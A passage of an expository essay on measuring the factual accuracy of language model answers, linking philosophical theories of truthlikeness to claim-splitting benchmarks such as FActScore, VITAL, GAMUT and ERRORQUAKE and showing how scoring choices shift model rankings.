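This is a problem for anyone who doesn't yet know which properties those are. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. In the ordinary vocabulary, "cold, rainy and windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and windy", because the two forecasts differ only about rain. But in the new vocabulary, the dry forecast is closer if it is also hot and windy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if we have evidence about which properties are genuine, we can assign probabilities to the candidates and weight the distances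 by those probabilities.

A benchmark designer can use this reply to exclude contrived claims, and existing extractors already exclude them because they imitate ordinary sentences. But the reply doesn't settle the biography example. A study of longevity would use age as its main variable, and no science implies that an age is less real than a date, though someone might argue that a birth and a death are events while an age is only the interval between them.

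Pavel Tichý and Graham Oddie deny that the two vocabularies express the same propositions, and Kit Fine has endorsed a similar response. Tichý and Oddie treat a possibility as a point in a space, whose identity depends partly on its position relative to the other points. In the ordinary space, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, rainy and windy" are neighbours because they differ on one question. In the other space, their supposed translations differ on all three questions, so they are not neighbours. The two pairs therefore cannot be the same, and at least one of the translations must be wrong. Miller's argument requires both to be right.

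The proof is valid if possibilities really have positions of this kind, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. Two groups of forecasters could observe the same weather and make what looks like the same prediction in their own words, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it, and neither could translate its result for the other. According to the encyclopedia, realists would still have to say that some vocabularies are better than others. This reply is no use for a benchmark, because an evaluator who adopted it would have to deny that "born in 1940, died in 2010" and "born in 1940, lived to 70" give the same information, and would still need to choose which facts to score.

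Peter Gärdenfors's psychological version of the idea is more helpful. He proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions of a space, meaning that anything between two cases of a property is also a case of it. "Minnesotan" fails this test in the ordinary space, but "rainy" fails it in the new one, so convexity alone gives no reason to prefer either space. Gärdenfors also collected linguistic and empirical evidence about the concepts people use, and evidence of that kind can give a reason to choose one space over the other.

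A different reply is that the questioner's interests determine the list of claims. Someone who asks when a person lived wants the dates of birth and death, so 1940–2010 is the better answer. Someone who asks when the person was born and how long they lived should prefer 1940–2000. These rankings don't contradict each other, because the two people asked different questions.

This reply may disappoint realists who want to say that science gets closer to the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A benchmark designer doesn't need to make that claim and can apply the reply by writing down a list of questions before seeing any answers. The designer should also convert each answer to fit that list. If the questions concern birth and death, "born in 1940, lived to 70" counts as one error, just as "born in 1940, died in 2010" does. Prompts such as "tell me about this person" are harder because they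 don't specify what the user wants to know. For these, the designer can ask representative users what they want to know, or score the answers on several reasonable lists of questions.

### The same biographies divided in seven ways

Developers of scoring programs have met this problem in practice. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) calculated FActScore for the same answers seven times, changing only the method used to extract claims. The answers were biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models, which Min and colleagues had released.

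Three of the methods reused prompts from FActScore, WiCE and a paper by Chen and colleagues. A fourth used FActScore's prompt with fewer worked examples, and a fifth gave the model a grammatical analysis of each sentence. PredPatt, an older program, derived claims from the grammar alone, and a language model then turned its output into readable sentences. Wanner and colleagues also wrote their own prompt, with worked examples in which each claim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things.

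| Extraction method | Claims per biography | Average FActScore, 12 models (%) | GPT-4 (%) | ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
| FActScore, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 34.9 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| FActScore | 32.6 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 33.8 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
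| WiCE | 20.2 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 |

The average score ranges from 24.1% to 35.3% for the same text. Most of that range is due to PredPatt, which often produced claims that were not in the biographies. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about someone's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Without PredPatt, the averages are within 2.3 points of each other. Dividing the text into more claims doesn't necessarily change the average, since the longest and shortest lists both give 33.0%.

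The ranking of the models is more stable than their scores. Four of the methods put all 12 models in the same order. FActScore with fewer examples swaps one pair of adjacent models, and WiCE swaps two. PredPatt moves GPT-4 from first place to third and swaps one other pair. So any of the six prompts would have led to much the same conclusions about which models were best.

That result comes from a fairly easy case. With FActScore's own prompt, the 12 models scored from 13.5% to 55.9%, and the pairs that changed places under the other prompts were at most 3.3 points apart. Today's leading models often differ by less than that. The texts were also all biographies in English, which tend to contain many simple facts.

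F1@K is more sensitive than precision to how an answer is divided, because it depends on the number of supported claims. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 21 supported claims when split with Wanner and colleagues' prompt and about 10 with WiCE's. With K fixed at 32, those averages give F1@K scores of about 0.56 and 0.40, although precision differs by only 3 points. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims, which offsets much of this difference because K falls when the extractor finds fewer claims. But developers who copy K from another paper should check that they are using the same extractor as that paper.

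Wanner and colleagues introduced DecompScore to compare extractors. It is the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. Their own prompt scored 42.3 and WiCE's scored 20.0. They argue that the best extractor gives the best estimate of a text's "true" factual precision. This is reasonable when the problem is invented or omitted claims, but it assumes that a text has one correct division into claims. The birth and death example shows that two equally faithful lists can give different results.

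Philosophers have disagreed about what the smallest units would be. Wanner and colleagues based their prompt partly on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which the simplest facts are properties and relations of individual things. Ludwig Wittgenstein's similar theory required elementary propositions to be independent of each other, but "this spot is red" and "this spot is green" both look elementary and cannot both be true. Wanner and colleagues avoid this problem by not requiring independence. That makes it easier to locate errors in a text, but counting claims is a sound measure of truthlikeness only when the claims are independent.

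Even the most fine-grained of the seven methods did not split sentences as far as possible. None of them separated the day, month and year in a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death on April 29, 1980. If an answer gets only the day wrong, the date counts as one false claim when the extractor keeps it whole, but as two true claims and one false claim when the extractor splits it.

### When splitting makes the verdicts worse

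Dividing an answer also affects how accurately the checker judges it. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested this by asking whether a whole text was supported. They compared checking the text in one piece with splitting it, checking each claim and combining the results. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50:

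| Texts and checker | Undivided | VeriScore's extractor | FActScore's extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Splitting helped in some cases and did serious harm in others. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A small claim is easier to check, but each additional claim requires another search, which can return misleading evidence, and the extractor can make mistakes of its own. In their simplified model, the change in accuracy is

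A(small) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the checker's accuracy on texts of a given size, E is the combined error from extraction and many searches, and e is the error from one search. Suppose that e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker that improves from 60% on whole texts to 75% on small claims gains about 7 points. A strong one that improves from 90% to 92% loses about 7.

They also varied the size of the text and the number of pieces separately. They built 3,000 texts, each from one to nine claims, and had GPT-4o divide each text into a set number of pieces. For texts with one claim, the F1 score of the final verdicts fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts with nine claims, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces was never larger than the number of claims in the text.

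*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into two to four facts each made almost no difference for GPT-4 and gave mixed results for specialised checkers. Since splitting also took two to four times as much computation, it advised against the practice until someone showed a clear benefit. That is good advice for a system that gives one verdict on a short claim, but a claim-counting score has to split an answer into claims to count them.

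The effect of splitting a claim also depends on the evidence the checker receives. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when the checker received evidence specific to each smaller claim. When the checker instead received the original claim's evidence for every smaller claim, splitting barely changed F1 on that dataset and lowered it by 0.07 on another.

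Rigid templates can do more damage. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and checked each part separately. On FEVER, a standard set of short claims, this reduced the accuracy of the model Gemma2-9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. The parts lost the context of the full claim, and evidence could support each part without supporting the claim as a whole. When the model reassessed the extracted evidence against the full claim, accuracy recovered to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting had reduced accuracy, this step recovered 53% of the loss.

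### How much context belongs in a claim

These losses have led developers to put more context into each claim, but then one wrong detail can make an otherwise correct claim count as wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a passage saying that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims, one about Europe and one that combines the population with the year and the exclusion. If only the year is wrong, the whole second claim counts as wrong and the precision is 0.5.

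TriQua stores the population as a core statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. It counts the core statement and each qualifier separately, and counts repeated qualifiers only once. The passage has four units and only the year is wrong, so it scores 0.75. Attaching the qualifiers keeps the context together for the search, and counting them separately allows partial credit.

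Under the rule for partial credit, a unit counts as unsupported only if it contains the text that the checker marked as wrong. If the population figure is wrong and the checker marks only that figure, the year and the exclusion still earn credit, and the passage again scores 0.75. This is odd, because a correct year attached to a wrong figure gives the reader no true information about the population.

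Liu and colleagues compared their scores with human labels for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore project. With their main model, the correlation with the human scores was 0.893 for TriQua, 0.878 for VeriScore and 0.892 for RefChecker, a program that extracts simple three-part statements. The average error was 0.082 for TriQua, 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for RefChecker. These differences are small, so three different ways of dividing a biography put the answers in nearly the same order. The human score is the share of atomic facts that are supported, so close agreement means that a program reproduces the results of that division. It doesn't show whether another division would serve readers better.

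Other projects have tried to define directly how much context a claim should include. According to Liu and colleagues, Gunjal and Durrett's *Molecular Facts* adds a step after extraction that rewrites claims to make clear who or what they are about while adding as little as possible. Metropolitansky and Larson's Claimify (2025) evaluates extraction on whether the source text implies each claim, whether each claim makes sense on its own, and whether the list covers everything in the text that can be checked.

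The best unit also depends on the purpose. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) looked for likely errors without an external source by checking whether a model repeats a statement when it answers the same prompt again. Scoring individual claims generally worked better for this than scoring sentences. Smaller units help locate errors, even if they sometimes make a verdict on the whole text less reliable.

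### Errors that better extractors can remove

An extractor makes a mistake when it invents a claim, omits one, changes its meaning or leaves it too vague to check. Hu and colleagues had a model look for these mistakes and then revise the list of claims. On the ChatGPT answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this raised balanced accuracy from 57.9 to 67.0 with FActScore's extractor and from 67.3 to 68.3 with VeriScore's. The gap between the two extractors shrank from 9.4 points to 1.3, so most of the original difference came from correctable mistakes.

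Filtering out invented claims did less to make scores agree. When Wanner and colleagues removed every claim that the original sentence didn't support, the average scores for the six prompts rose from 33.0–35.3% to 35.6–38.0%, but the gap between the highest and lowest hardly changed. With PredPatt, the average rose to 27.6% and GPT-4 moved up to second place.

Researchers can also train an extractor to suit its checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that existing prompts produce claims whose size doesn't suit the checkers, and trained a program, DyDecomp, to decide when to split. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an extractor with rewards for correct verdicts and well-formed claims. Over six test settings, their extractor averaged 8 claims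 per text, against 23 for FActScore's prompt and fewer than 2 for DyDecomp. Verdicts based on its claims reached an F1 of 71.8%, against 65.5% for FActScore's prompt and 65.9% for DyDecomp.

This improves checking, but the reward favours claims that a particular checker handles well. A different checker might lead to different claims, and neither set would necessarily match what the user wanted to know.

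The dependence that Miller identified remains even if every claim is faithful to the answer and every verdict is correct. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) proposes three measures of a good extraction: the claims together cover the original text, the text supports each of them, and they don't overlap. "Born in 1940, died in 2010" and "born in 1940, aged 70 at death" do equally well on all three, although one list contains one error and the other contains two.

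The measure of overlap even gives a higher score to the list with all three facts. It groups claims when one implies another, then calculates the entropy of the groups, which rises with the number of equal-sized groups. No single fact about birth, death or age implies another, so the three facts form three groups and score 1.10, while any two of them score 0.69. But any two of the facts imply the third, so the longer list is redundant. The measure misses this because it only compares claims in pairs.

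Scoring the answers on several reasonable lists of claims would show whether a ranking depends on the choice of list. The ranking of 1940–2010 and 1940–2000 does, so an evaluator shouldn't rank them without knowing what the user asked. Ranking 1950–2000, aged 50, above 1940–2005, aged 65, is safer, because the first answer has fewer errors on three of the four lists in the table and the same number on the fourth. Someone could still invent terms that reverse this ranking, but no user would ask a question in those terms.

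## Do newer scores take account of near misses, importance and omissions?

A plain count gives every claim equal weight, even when everyone agrees on the list of questions. A wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong answer to what the user asked, a near miss lowers it as much as a large error, and omissions don't lower factual precision at all. Since 2025, several projects have replaced the plain count with scores that address one or more of these problems.

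### Weighting claims by importance

Suppose someone asks how many planets the solar system has, and a model writes a long paragraph that gives the number as nine but is otherwise correct. Its factual precision is high, because the wrong number is one claim among many. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, use this example to introduce VITAL, a group of scores that count only the claims that matter most for the question. A language model ranks the extracted claims by importance, ignoring whether they are true, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. Then

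VITAL precision = supported vital claims / all vital claims in the answer

VITAL recall is the share of the vital reference facts that an answer contains. A model compiles the reference facts from documents about the question, without seeing the answer. Two stricter scores record only whether the answer makes any unsupported vital claim and whether it omits any vital reference fact.

To test these scores, Wanner and colleagues built a dataset called VitalErrors. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions, each in a paragraph. GPT-4o then wrote two altered versions of every answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece made false, and changed as little else as possible. The table gives the averages for questions with a single correct answer, in per cent:

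| Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact made false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| VITAL precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall of all reference facts | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| VITAL recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers that omit a vital reference fact | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

A false key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and VITAL precision by 24. Removing the fact changed each score by less than a point. VITAL precision fell further mostly because it has a smaller denominator. The original answers contained about 22 claims, about 4 of them vital, so one more error lowers FActScore by 4 or 5 points and VITAL precision by more than 20. On open-ended questions, such as requests for a biography, 11 of 29 claims were vital, and the false fact lowered VITAL precision by only 7 points and FActScore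 by 5.

In terms of truthlikeness theory, VITAL gives equal weight to the vital questions and no weight to the rest. A model could therefore fill the rest of its answer with errors without lowering its VITAL precision.

The natural ranking of the three versions puts the original first, the one that omits the key fact second, and the one that gets it wrong last. VITAL precision produces this order in the table, but it scores the first two almost equally, so it hardly penalizes the omission. Recall ranks the false version above the incomplete one, partly because GPT-4o often removed neighbouring claims along with the key fact. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, it deleted the whole first sentence to make the incomplete version, but only changed "Apache" to "Sioux" to make the false one.

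The contrast measure (true claims minus φ times false ones) separates the three versions more clearly if it also takes account of importance. We can estimate it from the average claim counts and precisions, treating unsupported claims as false. With φ = 1 and only vital claims counted, it is about 2.0 for the original, 1.6 without the key fact and −0.1 with the false one. Counting all claims gives 14.6, 11.1 and 11.9, which again ranks the false version above the incomplete one.

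The stricter scores detect altered answers well in some cases, but they also flag many unaltered ones. On single-answer questions, 90% of the falsified answers had an unsupported vital claim, but so did 45% of the originals. Open-ended questions have about ten vital reference facts to cover, so almost every answer omits at least one. This was true of 87% of the originals and 91% of the answers with a fact removed.

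GPT-4o also chose the fact to alter and labelled the claims as vital, so the test partly measures how consistent GPT-4o's judgements are. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that importance is unclear for a biography, because nobody has established whether an occupation matters more than a birthplace. They also tried weights that fall steadily down the ranking, but consider that too strong an assumption for most cases and leave the choice of weights open. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the reference facts instead, by relevance and salience, so omitting an important fact lowers the score more than omitting a minor one.

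### Partial credit and contradictions

GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta AI, scores an answer against a checklist of what a complete answer should contain. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, wrote 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the checklists, which average 15 checks each, and human annotators corrected them. A judge model then marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If m, p, o and c are the numbers of checks with these four verdicts, the score is

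s = (m + 0.5p − 2c) / (m + p + o + 2c)

Chen and colleagues calculate s separately for answer-critical, valuable and background checks and combine the results with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A typical question has about six critical checks, six valuable ones and three or four background ones, so each critical check counts about twice as much as a valuable one.

GAMUT comes closer to the contrast measure than the other scores in this section. It gives 0 to an answer that covers nothing and −1 to one that contradicts everything, whereas F1@K gives both 0. GAMUT's penalty weight varies around 2 because each contradiction also increases the denominator. By the formula, if an answer with score s contradicts one more check that it had previously left out, it must meet 2 + s further checks to return to its old score. The penalty weight therefore rises from 1 for the worst possible answer to almost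 3 for a nearly perfect one.

With 20 equally important checks, answer A (4 true claims) scores 0.2 and answer B (14 true claims and 2 false) scores 0.45. After one more error, it would take about 2.2 more true claims to restore A's score and about 2.5 to restore B's. Factual precision penalizes a new error in either answer much more heavily than this score does.

The choice of −2 affects the ranking of real models. Over all the checks, Claude Opus 4.8 met 45.3%, partly met 13.5% and contradicted 2.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1%, partly met 11.5% and contradicted 5.9%. If we ignore the importance levels and use the contrast measure with half credit for partly met checks, the two models tie at φ = 1.8. Claude leads above that value, and it also leads in GAMUT's published ranking, where it scored 53.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest published score of the 14 models,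 58.7. On the same contrast calculation, it would stay ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 until φ reached about 6.

The ranking depends less on the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models identically when each judged the full set, and their scores for each model differed by at most 1.8 points.

Partial credit mostly goes to answers that are true but too weak, meaning that they leave open possibilities a complete answer would exclude. If the answer on the checklist is the plant *Daviesia longifolia*, "a Daviesia species" partly meets the check, because it gives the right genus without the species. If the answer is an engine displacement of 269 cubic inches, "between 250 and 300" also earns half credit.

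A near miss is different, because it rules out the truth. The judge's instructions list wrong dates as contradictions, so a birth year that is one year out would normally get −2, the same as one a century out. Trivial rounding is an exception and passes in full, so "around 270" meets the check for 269. The instructions also allow partial credit for an answer with "wrong specifics", which conflicts with the rule about dates. An answer that gives the right genus but the wrong species could fall under either rule.

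The average measure would rank the false claim "280" as closer to the truth than the range from 250 to 300. "280" is 11 cubic inches away, while the range is on average 13.5 away if every whole number in it counts equally. GAMUT instead gives the range half credit, and a judge that followed the instructions strictly would mark "280" as a contradiction.

The checklists also handle questions with many acceptable answers. For a question about dishes made with some ingredient, the checklist might require any two of seven dishes and then give extra credit for each one named. These checks overlap, since naming two dishes satisfies three of them. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't affect the score, whether or not the dish contains the ingredient. False claims lower the score only when they conflict with something on the checklist, so a model can invent other details without losing points.

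### How large is an error?

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) grades errors instead of only counting them. The benchmark puts 10,000 questions to 21 models with downloadable weights. Two language models rate each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication), in steps of 0.5. A date that is off by one but misleads nobody gets 0.5, and the wrong year for a major event gets 2. An answer built around the wrong person gets 3, and a confidently invented court case gets 4.

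This scale only partly measures distance from the truth. It also reflects whether the error is central to the question, whether a reader would act on it, and whether the model made something up. Those are good reasons to worry about an answer, but they can conflict with how close it is to the truth. An invented book title and a real book by someone else are both false answers to "what did she write?", and how a model arrived at them doesn't make either closer to the truth.

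We can compare the designs on a single fact, the birth year of someone born in 1900. The distances use the earlier example in which every year from 1800 to 2000 is possible. The other columns apply each benchmark's instructions and examples:

| Answer | Average distance | Credit in GAMUT | Severity in ERRORQUAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0 years | 1 | 0 |
| between 1890 and 1910 | 5.2 years | 0.5 | no example |
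| no year given | 50.2 years | 0 | no example |
| 1901 | 1 year | −2 | 0.5 to 2, depending on importance |
| 2000 | 100 years | −2 | more than 1 |

GAMUT has a penalty weight but doesn't measure how far definite errors are from the truth. ERRORQUAKE measures this distance roughly, but it combines it with harm and gives no guidance on how heavily to penalize omissions.

Wang's main finding is that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. To summarize severity, Wang borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes. If N is the number of errors of severity m or higher, then

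log₁₀ N = a − bm

A larger b means severe errors are rarer relative to mild ones. With b = 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b when scored by human consensus. With language-model judges alone, there were 31 such pairs.

The slope, b, can be misleading, as Wang's leading example shows. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions, but their slopes of 0.66 and 1.12 suggest that a much larger share of DeepSeek's errors were severe. Yet in Wang's table of expected errors per million questions, DeepSeek has 4,261 errors of severity 3 or higher and Ministral has 4,260. At severity 2.5 or higher, DeepSeek has fewer, 11,028 against 18,291. The slopes differ largely because the fitting procedure starts at a different severity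 for each model (0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral in the full results).

Direct counts support the general claim better. Wang compared the rates of errors at severity 3 or higher and found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with similar overall error rates. An auditor who wants to know how often a model makes serious mistakes should probably report the rate of these severe errors, not the slope.

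The ratings are only moderately reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, single ratings by two language-model judges agreed at 0.37, and the average of the two had a reliability of 0.55. For three human raters scoring 519 answers, the figures were higher, at 0.66 for single ratings and 0.85 for their average. A manual check of 340 answers that the language models had rated 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5.

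In a pilot study, human ratings reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels. Yet the ranking of models by b depends on having all nine. When Wang merged the levels, the new rankings correlated with the original at only 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Because the ranking changes this much when levels are merged, it is weak evidence about which model makes worse errors.

Wang also reports that none of the mildest errors are fabrications, but 39% of those rated between 2 and 4 are. Some of that pattern follows from the scale's design, because its top two levels apply only to fabrications.

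### Do scores fall steadily as errors are added?

Researchers can test a score by adding errors to a correct answer and checking that the score goes down. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, did this for 100 questions that people had typed into Google. They paraphrased each correct answer and then had a language model alter it in four steps, with more false details at each step. The table shows how closely the scores followed the five levels. A value of −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline under Pearson correlation, and a perfect ordering under Kendall's tau:

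| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with a small verifier (two versions) | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |
| One overall rating by a language model (six models) | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |

The program RAGAS splits the answer and a reference text into claims and compares them. Its average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, which matches the roughly 20% of facts that the last version left unchanged. The six models that gave overall ratings were fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025, so today's strongest models might do better.

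This is good evidence that claim counting tracks the number of errors, but little evidence that it tracks their size or importance. One test question is who the United States won its independence from. The first altered version of the answer moves the Declaration of Independence to August 5, the second also changes the year to 1781, and the third makes Independence Day an unofficial event. All three still correctly answer the question with British rule, and only the last version changes this to Spanish rule. A score that tracked what the user wanted to know would stay fairly high for the first three versions and drop sharply for the last, and this test would penalize it for doing so.

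*CTest-Metric* (2026) inserted errors into reports on CT scans. GREEN, a score for such reports, fell by 0.08 and 0.13 at the two lower error levels and by 0.61 when the reports contained many errors. BERTScore, which compares the wording of two texts, fell by only 0.02 with many errors. A score based on counting should fall only slightly for a single error in a long report, but that small drop could hide a mistake that would change a patient's treatment.

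Tests like these must rank errors by severity, and any ranking favours some measures of truthlikeness over others. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) damages correct answers in five steps of increasing severity. Removing a name or date is the second step and changing a date by a few years is the third, so a near miss counts as worse than an omission. The contrast measure gives the same order, because it scores every false claim below silence. The average measure reverses the order in the birth-year example, where it places 1901 far closer to the truth than no year at all. A score that credited near misses as the average measure does would therefore look faulty in this test.

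### Scoring against a complete set of facts

To measure omissions properly, an evaluator needs to know everything a complete answer should contain. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 racing, where this is nearly possible. Timing data record when each driver stopped, which tyres they used and where they finished. Fixed rules turn these records into a list of facts for each strategic decision. Models received the data and had to explain the decision. Their recall is the share of listed facts they stated correctly, which makes it a true recall, unlike the recall term in F1@K.

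The results for explanations in Portuguese show the effect most clearly:

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.4 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.4 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.3 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

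The most precise model has the lowest F1, and the least precise has the highest. Precision varies by only 7 points here and recall by 38, so recall largely determines the F1 ranking. The precision and F1 rankings also differ in English and Spanish, but the most precise model falls less far. In English, Claude has the highest precision and the second-highest F1, behind Grok.

The contrast measure combines the two quantities differently from F1, so it can be used to check the result. The averages imply that Claude made about 9.5 supported and 2.2 unsupported claims per Portuguese answer, while Grok made about 3.8 and 0.5. If unsupported claims count as false and none of the supported ones repeat each other, Claude's answers are closer to the truth unless φ is above 3.4. Someone who gives errors that much weight could therefore still prefer Grok's short answers.

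Santillana found the same disagreement between precision and F1 in weather forecasts, though milder, because each weather record contains only a few facts to omit. In another experiment, Santillana asked the models to state every fact the data supported. Average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that the original prompt didn't cause the low coverage. But such a large fall after a request for completeness is strange, and it may have another cause. In some of Santillana's runs, failed claim extractions had counted as zeros and reversed a ranking until a rerun corrected them.

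Even this set of facts is complete only for the types of fact the rules cover. One model named a driver's teammate and described a fight for the championship, neither of which was in its data. The extractor had no category for these claims, so the answer still received a perfect precision score.

### Why most questions have no complete set

Unlike a pit stop, a person's life doesn't have a limited number of recorded details. For an open question, someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and many different selections can make a good answer. In practice, the reference facts come from whichever documents the evaluator collected. The original open-ended answers in VitalErrors covered only 24% of their reference facts, although 84% of their claims were supported. Such low recall could mean that the answers left out important things, or that they chose different facts from those in the documents.

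An incomplete list of facts can also reverse a comparison between two answers. Suppose the list contains only 5 of the 20 true facts, and answer A states 4 of those 5 while answer B states 3. A's recall is then 0.8 and B's is 0.6, although B states 14 of the 20 true facts and A states only 4.

The damage is greater when a grader marks everything outside the references as wrong. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured this for short factual answers. Exact matching against a reference list rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The causes included missing entries, different wording and errors in the references. In a larger dataset, about 30% of the answers that reference-based labels marked as incorrect were correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

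A stronger judge still gives some correct answers low scores if it sees only the same references. On 26 correct answers that the labels had rejected, language models with only the references gave average scores between 0.29 and 0.34. When the models also had retrieved facts, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.78.

These mistakes are all in the same direction, so collecting more answers doesn't cancel them out. They can also affect how a system behaves. Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose a rule for adjusting a model's stated confidence. In a system that gave only answers with at least 80% confidence, the chosen rule withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, but only 8 more wrong ones. That result comes from 141 answers, and in a second sample the rule's disadvantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

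Feng and colleagues' own grader, FactForm, accepts answers that match a reference and checks the others against facts retrieved from Wikipedia. If those facts don't show whether an answer is correct, it gets 0.85 if it is less specific than the reference and 0.6 if it gives only some of the requested items. GAMUT would give both about 0.5. Feng and colleagues set these scores by hand so that verdicts a judge easily confuses would get similar scores. This makes the grader more stable, but it doesn't mean that a less specific answer is 85% of the way to the truth.

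When a long answer makes a true claim that is missing from the references, it is safest to check that claim separately. On the contrast measure with φ = 5, marking the claim false lowers the score six times as much as ignoring it, compared with counting it as true. A heavy penalty for errors is therefore less fair when the references are less complete.

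## When should a model state a claim it is unsure of?

An evaluator scores an answer after finding out which of its claims are true, but the model must choose which claims to include using only evidence that makes some more probable than others. Philosophers have studied the same choice by asking what a fallible person should believe.

### Expected truthlikeness

Critics of truthlikeness have posed a dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If we can find out the truth, we don't need to know how close to it we are, and if we can't, we can't know that either. The usual reply is that people often estimate things they cannot observe. Nobody can see how biased a coin is, but a few dozen tosses give a reasonable estimate. In 1977 Niiniluoto proposed estimating truthlikeness in a similar way. The expected truthlikeness of a statement is the truthlikeness it would have in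 each possible world, weighted by the probability of that world on the evidence:

expected truthlikeness of A = Σ (truthlikeness of A if world i is actual) × P(world i)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that it is hot and, independently, a 60% chance that it is rainy. On the contrast measure with φ = 1 and three questions, the forecast "hot and rainy" scores 0.67 if both claims are true, 0 if only one is, and −0.67 if neither is. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04, so the forecast's expected truthlikeness is 0.33. The expected truthlikeness of "hot" alone is 0.27. The longer forecast is therefore expected to be closer to the whole truth, even though it is much less likely to be entirely true.

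This estimate can mislead. Suppose there are 8 planets, and someone believes there are either 7 or 100. They then learn, correctly, that there are more than 7, and conclude that there are 100. Based on their evidence, they would estimate that they have reached the whole truth, but their average distance from it has risen from 46.5 to 92.

### The author who apologises in the preface

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a new book. Readers found mistakes in all of the author's earlier books, so the author reasonably writes in the preface that this one must contain errors too. The author now believes each claim and also believes that at least one of them is false, and those beliefs cannot all be true.

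If a language model's answer makes 40 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 13%. If the model had to be confident that the whole answer was true, it would have to cut most of the claims.

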